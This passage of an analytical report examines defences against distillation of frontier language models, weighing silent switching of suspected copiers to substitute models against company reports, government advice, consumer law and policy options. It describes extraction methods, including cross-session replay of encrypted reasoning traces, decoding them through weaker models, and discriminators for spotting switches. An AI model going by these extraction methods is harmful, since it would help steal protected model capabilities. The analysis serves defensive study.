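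An owner could use a substitute that is weaker only in a sensitive field such as cybersecurity. Most genuine users switched to it by mistake would then notice no difference. Javaheri and colleagues consider defences limited to one field sensible for a similar reason. OpenAI's concern about harmless coding tasks is a problem for this plan, because a substitute that still helps with ordinary programming may teach some of the skills the owner wants to withhold.

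None of these language-model studies tests the defence from start to finish, with a detector flagging accounts, a substitute answering them, and the copier training a clone on the mixture of answers. Dai and Dong's Knowledge Trap flags sessions but doesn't switch models. Javaheri and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that, as far as they knew, the only real-time defences that providers had deployed acted on single responses.

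A realistic test would give the copier real answers until it is flagged and substitute answers afterwards, then let it train its clone further with reinforcement learning. The test would compare that clone with one trained only on the real answers, and measure how much worse the service became for genuine users switched by mistake. The earlier experiment with school maths suggests that the real answers could matter more than the choice of substitute.

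## What companies report from deployed services

Anthropic and OpenAI could run such a test more easily than any university group, because they face real extraction attempts, serve real customers and control which model answers. So far they have mostly published descriptions of their defences and figures from their own monitoring, such as how many accounts they acted against and how often an attack succeeded. These figures don't show how good a clone becomes when it trains on whatever the defences let through.

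The companies also produced all of these figures themselves. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, from a French technology site, notes that Anthropic's latest results are not an independent audit. OpenAI's best-known percentages come from an internal test. Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the problem. According to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, they have pushed the US government to act against distillation by Chinese companies and framed it as a threat to national security.

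### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges mentioned at the start to three Chinese developers, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the queries aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
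| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Single queries were weak evidence of extraction. Anthropic describes a typical prompt that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many genuine customers might send a similar prompt, but it became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. To identify the developers, Anthropic used internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. A detector that examines one query at a time would miss most of this evidence.

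The total of 16 million depends on Anthropic's own judgement. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described these as interactions "that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts". Some of them must have been hard to judge, because the developers reached Claude through resellers, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic hasn't explained how it separated the copying from those requests.

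If the figures are accurate, the average account sent about 670 queries (16,000,000 / 24,000). The next table shows what the copiers would have collected if Anthropic had switched every account to a substitute model after a fixed number of real answers.

| Real answers before the switch | Share of the average account's exchanges | Total over 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 240,000 |
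| 100 | 15% | 2.4 million |
| 300 | 45% | 7.2 million |

In the earlier experiment with school maths, 10,000 answers raised a small model's score by 15.9 points. A campaign of this size could collect more than twice as many answers with one real answer per account. Teaching a large model to write software as an agent probably takes far more examples, so an early switch would still have denied these copiers much of the data they needed. But a detector that judges each account separately would have to work within the first few dozen queries, and Liu and colleagues' batches of 1,500 queries are more than twice what the average account sent in total.

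The number of queries per account also varied widely around the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so if there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 queries each. Later campaigns seem to have sent far fewer queries per account. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) as reporting that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days. That is about 56 per account, or fewer than six a day.

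### How quickly a copier can change course

Anthropic detected MiniMax's extraction campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This suggests that a copier who discovers a substitute could move just as fast. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic announced the new model, while a silent switch is meant to go unnoticed. But a copier who can redirect millions of queries to a different model in a day can presumably abandon a batch of suspect accounts just as quickly.

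The episode gives mixed evidence about using an older model as the substitute. MiniMax clearly preferred the newest model, so being limited to an older one would have been a real loss. But more than half of its traffic apparently didn't move to it within the first day. Perhaps MiniMax hadn't yet switched the rest, or still found the older model's answers worth buying for some purposes.

Copiers wanted grades and practice tasks as well as answers to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a rubric so that the grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic adds that copiers generate tens of thousands of tasks for a model to practise on. A default model would often be good enough for both jobs, because grading a program or inventing an exercise can be easier than writing the best solution. A decoy could do more damage by giving bad programs high grades, but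 a copier could detect this by having it grade a few programs of known quality.

### How copiers reached the hidden reasoning

Later in 2026, the companies' reports concentrated on reasoning traces. Providers hide these from customers, but a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI encrypts the trace and sends it to the customer's software, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The software then sends the encrypted trace back with each later request.

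Copiers found they could take the encrypted block from one conversation, put it into another, and ask the model there to write out the block's contents. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the service decrypted the block for them. Moonshot used a version of this on Claude, according to Anthropic, which calls it a "cross-session replay attack".

Independent researchers found that using a weaker model helped them recover a frontier model's encrypted reasoning. In tests in early July on services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they gave the encrypted reasoning to a less capable model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. This is outside evidence that the companies had closed those routes, though not that they had closed others.

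A switching defence could make this attack easier. A handler that moves a flagged user to an older model mid-conversation will normally pass on the conversation so far. If that includes the protected model's encrypted reasoning, which the owner was trying to protect, the copier may find it easier to extract from the older model. The handler can avoid this by removing the reasoning before it switches, but a wrongly flagged user would then get a weaker model that also lacks the reasoning behind the earlier responses.

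### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides the new measures into three groups: limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and penalties for persistent offenders.

The limits on reasoning differ between models. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can no longer change certain parts of an earlier conversation. Older Claude models with weaker protections can't read reasoning traces from the recent ones. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace. These rules don't depend on judging who is copying, so they can't single out a customer by mistake. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers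 still had to change their software to fit the rules.

The classifier has two stages. Anthropic had already built a system of this kind to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a first stage that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate second stage. The first stage can be oversensitive because its flags only lead to another check.

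If the first stage flags 5% of genuine exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, only 0.05% of genuine exchanges are blocked, and the more compute-intensive classifier examines only about one exchange in 20. But an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage catches 98% of the attacks that reach it, the two together catch about 96%.

According to KultureGeek, teams inside and outside Anthropic attacked the filters, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. Anthropic has since blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or repeat it inside tags. The classifier covers Anthropic's stronger recent models, but weaker ones may not have it. An owner planning to switch copiers to one of those weaker models would need to protect it first.

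Anthropic responds to persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and a charge for some blocked queries. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after an operation began. The Moonshot traffic described above averaged about 1,250 requests an hour, so a campaign stopped after two hours at that rate would have sent about 2,500. But Anthropic said in February that when it bans one account, a new one takes its place.

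### Charging for blocked queries

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers. The aim is to make repeated attempts expensive. If blocked attempts are free, a copier can keep rephrasing a request until one version works, and pays only for that one. If every attempt costs the same, the formula is

cost per successful extraction = price per attempt / success rate

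If each attempt costs five cents and 1% of attempts succeed, each extracted trace costs $5 on average instead of five cents. Silent switching has a similar effect because the copier keeps paying for answers that are worth less.

Clubic reports that Anthropic accepts that its filters will reject some legitimate requests, and genuine customers may also have to pay for these blocked requests. That seems hard to defend, but a customer silently switched to a substitute model would pay for every weaker answer and would not know to ask for a refund.

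Anthropic also gave up income, since it says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. An owner who switched those accounts to a cheap substitute would have kept the income and saved on computation. That incentive is one reason to be careful about letting owners judge how often they switch people by mistake. Billing for blocks creates a weaker version of the same incentive.

### The false positive rate has no stated unit

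The Straits Times, The Tribune, KultureGeek and Clubic report that Anthropic's false positive rate is below 0.1%, but none says whether this is per query, per conversation or per account. KultureGeek also reports that Anthropic charges for a blocked request only where it estimates that the filter's error rate is below 0.1%.

The rate probably refers to the share of genuine requests that a filter blocks, the usual meaning. If so, the share of blocks that are mistakes again depends on how rare copying is. Suppose a service receives 100 million genuine requests a day and a copying campaign sends 30,000, roughly the daily volume of the Moonshot traffic. At a rate of 0.1%, the filter would block 100,000 genuine requests. Even if it caught every request from the copier, about 77% of its blocks would be mistakes. At 0.001%, the same filter would block 1,000 genuine requests, and about 3% of its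 blocks would be mistakes.

Anthropic's "less than 0.1%" could mean a rate just under 0.1% or one as low as 0.001%. An owner deciding whether to switch flagged users to a decoy would need to know which is closer. The filter will also probably block genuine requests from researchers who study how models reason, and from developers who ask a model to explain its steps in detail, much more often than requests from people who want help with an email.

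### What fell by 90 to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the company's new methods reduced the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times, this is based on copiers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, so the percentage refers to hidden reasoning. Copiers can still collect final answers, and the percentage doesn't show whether they collect fewer of those.

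The distinction matters because, in the earlier experiments, students trained on reasoning rebuilt from visible summaries and answers did nearly as well after reinforcement learning as students trained on full traces. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. Results from small models on maths may not carry over to the skills that Moonshot or MiniMax wanted, but a hundredfold fall in stolen reasoning could still reduce the clone's quality by much less.

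The range is also wide, since a copier keeps ten times as much data after a 90% cut as after a 99% cut. Even a 90% cut may leave the copier with much of the benefit. In the school maths experiment, losing 90% of the answers removed only about half of it.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and new defences push copiers towards methods it may not recognise. Suppose copiers used to extract 1,000 traces a day and Anthropic detected all of them. If they now extract 210 and Anthropic detects only 10, the measured fall is 99% but the real fall is 79%. The published figures don't rule out this kind of error.

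KultureGeek also notes that the measurement covers only Anthropic's own platform, so copiers may have moved to other suppliers. It adds that Anthropic acknowledges it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system. Even so, closing the replay route should have cut the extraction that depended on it.

### OpenAI's reports

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed an extraction campaign against its own models. The activity began at a low level at the start of July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that used an extraction pattern, as The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports. OpenAI then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July.

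That is about four suspicious requests per user over the two days. The users may have sent others, since OpenAI counted only requests that fitted the pattern. But a detector that needs a long history of suspicious queries from each user would have been useless here. PRADA, for example, doesn't begin its test until it has more than 100 distances to compare. With so few requests per user, the owner has to recognise individual requests as suspicious or link the users to one another.

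OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether everyone involved was working for the same actor. Tom's Hardware notes that the requests were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI gave no success rate. The September report is therefore good evidence that somebody tried to extract reasoning on a large scale, but readers can infer little from it about how much they got.

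OpenAI responded by banning or restricting accounts, tightening its sign-up process and adding a check that can stop an answer partway through if the text seems to expose reasoning. OpenAI still had to extend these protections to the copies of its models that partner companies host, so someone trying to copy a model could look for a partner with weaker checks.

A second report followed on 20 November, three days after OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests for its reasoning and added classifiers that check both requests and answers. It also tied each reasoning trace to the conversation that produced it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* that if a customer edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new model's traces.

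OpenAI tested these measures by having six models act as attackers. The attackers could adapt their approach to what the system did.

| Reasoning that the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is better evidence than a count of banned accounts, because the attackers tried to get around the defence and OpenAI published figures for before and after. A 60-fold improvement is a fairer summary than the 270-fold one in the first row, which has had most of the attention, because a copier can choose the easier route. That route used to succeed 54.0% of the time and now succeeds 0.9% of the time.

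At the highest old success rate, the 16,000 July requests would have yielded 8,640 traces, compared with 144 at the highest new rate of 0.9%. These figures give only a sense of scale, because the real requests differed from the attacks in the test. A copier with more accounts could also send more requests, and a million requests at the 0.9% rate would yield 9,000 traces.

The comparison changes both the model and its safeguards, so GPT-6.2 Astra may be better at recognising a trick simply because it is a more capable model. Okdiario reports that OpenAI is adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, and rerunning the test on that model would help separate the two effects. The attackers were six models, and a patient human team might find something they missed.

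Like Anthropic's percentage, OpenAI's figures are about reasoning traces. Neither result applies to a copier who uses only final answers and summaries. In OpenAI's own study of student models, that material gave the better result at smaller computing budgets.

Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in unauthorised distillation, and that the numbers rose over the summer. The rise could mean more copying, better detection, or the same copiers returning under new names. Some of the accounts may also belong to innocent customers. Semafor lists scoring the model's responses and generating large amounts of synthetic data among the signs OpenAI looks for, and companies do both when they test a model or build a training set for a permitted purpose.

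### Whether either company switches copiers to another model

The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI have described block requests, limit or ban accounts, and restrict what the protected model reveals. Neither company has described switching flagged users to a substitute model.

Either company could still be silently switching suspicious users to a substitute model. In February, Anthropic was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", which could mean altering answers or using a substitute. OpenAI "restricted" some accounts without saying how. A company that used silent switching would have good reason not to announce it, even though US agencies now recommend a version of it. But an undisclosed system with no published results provides no evidence about whether switching works.

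These reports describe one case of rerouting, by a suspected copier. Anthropic found that queries addressed to Moonshot's Kimi models had been going to Claude. They included a request to analyze closed-circuit television surveillance, which Anthropic linked to China's People's Liberation Army.

This complicates the idea of a false positive. Most people who typed a question into Kimi presumably just wanted an answer. If Anthropic had detected the accounts and silently switched them to a decoy, those people would have received false answers, with no Anthropic account and nobody to complain to. The same goes for the unrelated customers whose requests the resellers mixed in with the copying. Many of them may have been breaking Anthropic's rules on who can use Claude, which is a reason to refuse them service but hardly justifies giving them a wrong answer about a medicine or a bridge. A weaker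 default model would harm them much less than a decoy, and if Anthropic blocked the accounts, the reseller would at least know to find them another model.

### Switching for safety is a different problem

A provider can also send a flagged request to a less capable model for safety reasons. This safety fallback resembles switching a suspected copier to a substitute model, but it is weak evidence about whether switching would stop copying.

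A safety fallback works if the substitute model is too weak to give the harmful answer. If a user asks for a program that exploits a flaw in a bank's software and the weaker model can't write it, the switch has succeeded, whatever the user does next. But a copier can ask for something harmless, such as sorting some invoices, which the weaker model can probably do well. The copier then adds the answer to a training set, where it is nearly as useful as the protected model's answer would have been. A substitute meant to stop copying therefore also has to give answers that are of little use for training.

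A safety filter also looks for different things than an extraction detector does. It flags dangerous requests, but someone can copy a model without sending any. OpenAI worries that a student model can learn offensive cyber skills from ordinary coding and defensive tasks, which a safety filter would still let the strongest model answer. Anthropic's two-stage jailbreak system doesn't use a substitute model.

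A provider can also tell users about a safety fallback. Suppose a security engineer at the bank asks about the flaw to fix it, and the filter sends the request to the weaker model. If the provider adds a notice to the answer, the engineer can check the answer more carefully or apply for access to the stronger model. The notice also helps someone with bad intentions learn which requests trigger the filter, but it doesn't give them the exploit. Telling a copier about a switch would defeat much of its purpose, because the copier could discard the substitute's answers and open another account.

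A safety fallback can also be brief, covering one request and returning the engineer to the usual model for the next, because the next request may be harmless. Copying builds up over thousands of harmless requests, so a defence against it has to keep the account on the substitute for a long time, and a wrongly flagged engineer would get weaker answers to everything. For these reasons, a low rate of complaints about a visible, temporary safety fallback would be weak evidence of how customers would fare under a silent, lasting switch.

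## Official and industry advice on switching users silently

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended silent switching in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory published on 8 September. The agencies accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

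In April, a White House memo promised to help develop best practices against such copying. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, expected the memo's measures to make some difference but not to stop Chinese laboratories. The September advice is more specific, though not binding. The agencies recommend that companies detect suspicious activity, "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with one another.

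### What the agencies recommend

Help Net Security reports different advice for suspected and confirmed copying. When a provider suspects copying, it can limit the depth of the model's reasoning, have the model reach the correct answer by a different path, or make its style inconsistent. It can also route suspected users to a less capable model without telling them. Once the provider has confirmed malicious copying, it can alter the responses, also without telling the users.

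The options for suspected users are closer to a default model than to a decoy, because none involves false information. The advice for confirmed cases is looser and could cover false answers. The advisory's summary blurs this distinction by recommending altered responses for attempts that are only "suspected". It also sets no standard of proof and doesn't mention appeals.

Some of these changes may protect little, because approximate reasoning was nearly as useful to student models in the earlier experiments. Varied but correct reasoning might even help a copier, since varied solutions can make good training data. The answers of a less capable model at least can't demonstrate skills it lacks.

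The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to outputs. Researchers developed it to hide individual records in a dataset, but a clone can learn a general skill without any particular record. Help Net Security notes that stronger noise can make the model less accurate, and this would affect every customer who received it.

Most of the signs that the agencies list have innocent explanations too.

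| Sign of copying | A genuine customer who might show it |
|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | An airline's support chatbot |
| A new subscription that quickly reaches its limit | A developer moving a project from another provider |
| Several accounts that behave alike | A class working through the same exercise |
| Thousands of queries on one topic | A company testing the model before buying it |
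| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | An employee travelling abroad |

Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* warns that organisations whose employees share accounts could trigger false positives. Several signs together are better evidence than one, but the airline's chatbot could easily show three of them. Because few customers are copiers, even a small false-positive rate can mean that most flagged accounts are legitimate.

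### The industry's earlier brief

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had covered the same problem in February in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The paper describes how copiers work but doesn't recommend a particular defence or mention substitute models or silent switching.

The brief is more useful in explaining why extraction is hard to detect. One extraction method is to give the model a draft chain of reasoning and ask for a critique, which reveals how the model would have solved the problem. Another is to ask it to grade an answer and explain its criteria in full. The Forum notes that people can also use either method for benign reasons.

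In a third method, the copier trains a program called a discriminator to distinguish the protected model's answers from the clone's, then trains the clone until the discriminator can't tell them apart. The copier might also be able to use the discriminator to detect a silent switch to a substitute, because it has learned what the protected model's answers look like.

The Forum wants safeguards that don't impede legitimate research and development. A company could follow both documents by switching very few accounts, but the brief doesn't endorse the agencies' approach.

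### How long silence fools a copier

According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies advise silence because a copier who learns of the switch can route around it. The copiers they describe use software that automatically sends requests by another route when a provider blocks the first. The software can act at once on the error that a block usually returns, but a weaker answer comes with no error, so the copier has to notice the drop in quality.

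Copiers can change targets quickly once they have a reason to, as Anthropic found with MiniMax. But the agencies also report that copiers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", so some are already checking whether they have been switched to a substitute model. A copier with several access routes could also send the same question through two of them and compare the answers.

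The benefit of switching silently is therefore roughly the number of queries a copier wastes before noticing. Suppose a campaign sends 30,000 requests a day and the provider switches all of its accounts at once. The copier tests for a switch every week, and each test has a 75% chance of detecting it, about the rate in one of the audits described earlier. On average, the copier notices after nearly six days and has wasted about 175,000 requests. With daily tests, it wastes about 25,000.

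A genuine customer flagged by mistake probably never runs such a test. If they send 50 queries a day and nobody reviews their account for three months, they receive about 4,500 answers from the substitute. A silent switch may therefore last months for them, compared with days for a careful copier.

Silence still has some value, because many copiers may be bad at testing for a switch, and testing costs them money. But most of the benefit comes in the first days or weeks, while the harm to a genuine user lasts as long as the switch. This favours a short silence over an indefinite one.

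### Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried a form of silent restriction in June 2026, though not to prevent extraction. When it released Claude Fable 5, it limited the model's help with developing frontier language models. It wanted to restrict anyone seeking help building a model, whether or not they were training a clone on Claude's answers.

Fortune (2026) reports that the model's system card, the document describing its tests and safeguards, described the limits as "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. By contrast, Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology sent the request to a less capable model and showed the user a notice.

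Reports differ on what happened to the hidden cases. Fortune describes interventions that made Fable 5 itself less effective, while Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes rerouting to a lesser model. Only rerouting would be switching to a substitute. Engadget also reports that the model's documentation didn't disclose the restriction, but Fortune and Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, both say the system card did.

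Researchers objected strongly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the covert approach "shockingly hostile". Within days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. According to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for refusals.

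Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives. This may be because visible limits show people which requests trigger them, so a provider may have to broaden the limits to catch those who rephrase.

The 0.03% of requests affected came from a small group, so they made up a larger share of that group's traffic. If AI developers sent 0.3% of all traffic and only they encountered the limits, one in ten of their requests would have been affected. Silently switching suspected copiers would also mostly affect a few kinds of customer, such as those who run large tests or generate training data for permitted uses.

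The episode is good evidence of how customers react to hidden limits. It is weaker evidence of how they would react to hidden defences against copying, because Anthropic's limits applied to ordinary AI researchers whom nobody accused of using fraudulent accounts. Customers might accept more secrecy in a defence they believed was aimed at fraud.

### Who pays for the wasted queries

A copier who isn't told about the switch wastes both money and time querying the substitute model. Many copiers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, which lowers the price of each wasted query, so the lost time may matter more to them than the money.

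Genuine customers who are switched also pay for the substitute's answers. Engadget reports that researchers who encountered Fable 5's hidden limits were concerned that they had spent tokens and money on a model that didn't do what they expected.

A provider that bills by the token can't keep the switch secret without charging for the protected model. Suppose that model costs $25 per million tokens and the default model costs $5. Charging the $5 price would reveal the switch on the bill, but at the $25 price, a wrongly flagged customer who uses two million tokens overpays by $40.

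The provider could record the price difference and refund it once a review clears the customer. It would then have no financial reason to switch too many people or to leave them switched for too long. A flat monthly subscription has no price difference to refund, but the provider could credit the days the customer spent on the substitute.

### A downgrade compared with a ban

Defenders of silent switching can argue that a mild downgrade harms a genuine user less than a ban does. That is true for someone who uses the model to tidy up emails and would hardly notice the change, but less true for an engineer checking software for a bank. The engineer could take the work to another provider after a ban, but would unknowingly rely on weaker checks after a silent downgrade.

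The Next Web objects that every false positive under the agencies' advice is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers "with no way to know". These customers can't appeal because they don't know they were switched, and the provider loses the complaints that would have shown where its detector goes wrong. The provider may still hear that the model "seems worse", but people also say this about models that haven't changed. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) collects complaints from the forum Hacker News, including some from users who believed that models had quietly declined but couldn't prove it. These anecdotes don't show that any provider had downgraded them.

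A silent downgrade should also be compared with an announced one, rather than with a ban. The provider could downgrade the user and tell them, as Anthropic now does for flagged requests to Fable 5. The engineer would keep a working model and know to check its answers more carefully. The mildness of a default model is therefore a reason to choose it over a ban or a decoy, but not a reason to hide the switch. The case for hiding it depends on what the copier would do with a notice.

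### Research, evaluations and trust

The agencies recognise that silent changes could harm AI safety researchers and third-party evaluators. They advise providers to tell both groups when they change the model, Help Net Security reports. But the provider first has to know who they are. SecureWorld doubts that behavioural signs can reliably separate a copying campaign from a large business customer or a benchmarking effort. The best detector in the earlier test on real chat traffic couldn't separate them either.

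A list of approved researchers would help those who work with the provider. It would miss students who pay for ordinary accounts and evaluators who avoid registering because they want to test what the public gets. Exempting researchers also gives people who want to copy the model a reason to pose as researchers.

Silently switching the wrong user could be dangerous. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can write software that breaks into a bank. The provider's detector flags the hundreds of similar requests, and the provider sends them to an older model, which fails. The evaluator then reports that the protected model lacks the skill, although the model other customers use may have it.

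Silent switching can also damage trust among customers whom the provider never switches. SecureWorld points out that the advisory has made the practice public, so heavy users may reasonably wonder whether their own answers come from a substitute model. A provider that has never used a substitute can't easily prove that it hasn't. The same doubt gives providers some protection, because copiers have to spend more on checking their data.

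### Consumer law in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Leaving out a fact can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice. Selling access to a named model and answering from another could qualify. A clear warning in the terms would weaken a deception claim, but one buried in a long document might not. The agencies' advisory is guidance and doesn't override the Act.

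The European Union has more specific rules for consumers in Directive 2019/770, which covers digital services that a trader supplies over time. A trader may change the service beyond what is needed to meet the contract only if the contract gives a valid reason for the change, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader informs the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the consumer generally has a right to advance notice and can end the contract.

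A silent switch seems to conflict with the duty to inform. A provider might argue that moving one suspicious account to another model doesn't count as a change to the service under the directive, or that the customer broke the contract first. The second argument wouldn't help against a customer flagged by mistake. The directive doesn't protect companies that buy access for their business, so their rights depend much more on the contract and national law.

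### Policies between silence and full notice

A provider could put a general notice in its terms saying that it may answer suspected copiers from another model. The provider could also name the possible substitutes and promise never to give deliberately false answers. Since everyone gets the same notice, it wouldn't reveal which accounts the provider has flagged. The reaction to Fable 5 suggests that the notice would have to be prominent. But a wrongly flagged customer still wouldn't know which of their answers came from the substitute.

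The provider could fix that by notifying the customer after an investigation, saying when the switch happened, listing the affected answers and refunding the difference in price. It could compile the list from the handler's log of which model answered each query. But a copier could use the list to remove the substitute's answers from its training set. The provider could avoid this by notifying only customers it has cleared, but genuine customers who fail the review would then never be told about the switch.

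Human review would reduce those mistakes. If OpenAI switched 10,000 accounts a week, which is within the range it already acts against, and spent ten minutes reviewing each, it would need about 1,670 hours of work a week, or 42 full-time reviewers. A company of OpenAI's size could afford this. Harder cases would take longer, and reviewers would need evidence beyond the queries that caused the flag.

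A deadline would make the review more useful. The provider could switch a suspected account silently for at most seven days. If no reviewer confirmed the suspicion by then, the account would return to the protected model or get a visible notice. A customer who sends 50 queries a day would receive at most 350 weaker answers. This keeps the agencies' distinction between suspected and confirmed copying but rules out an indefinite downgrade based on suspicion alone. In most cases, the copier would still waste a week's queries, about as long as the switch stayed hidden in the example with weekly tests.

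The agencies already recommend better identity checks, and a provider could give verified customers stronger protection by promising never to switch them without telling them. A hospital could register its staff and explain why they share an account, which would also prevent some false flags. Some people would refuse to verify their identity. In The AI Downside's collection, several users facing possible identity checks to confirm their age said they would cancel instead, although a few forum comments aren't enough to tell how common this is.

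Copiers might also get verified accounts, perhaps by buying them from real customers. Under the promise, they would learn of every switch immediately. The provider would then have to rely on banning the person or company behind the account, so its identity checks would need to be good enough to stop them from signing up again.
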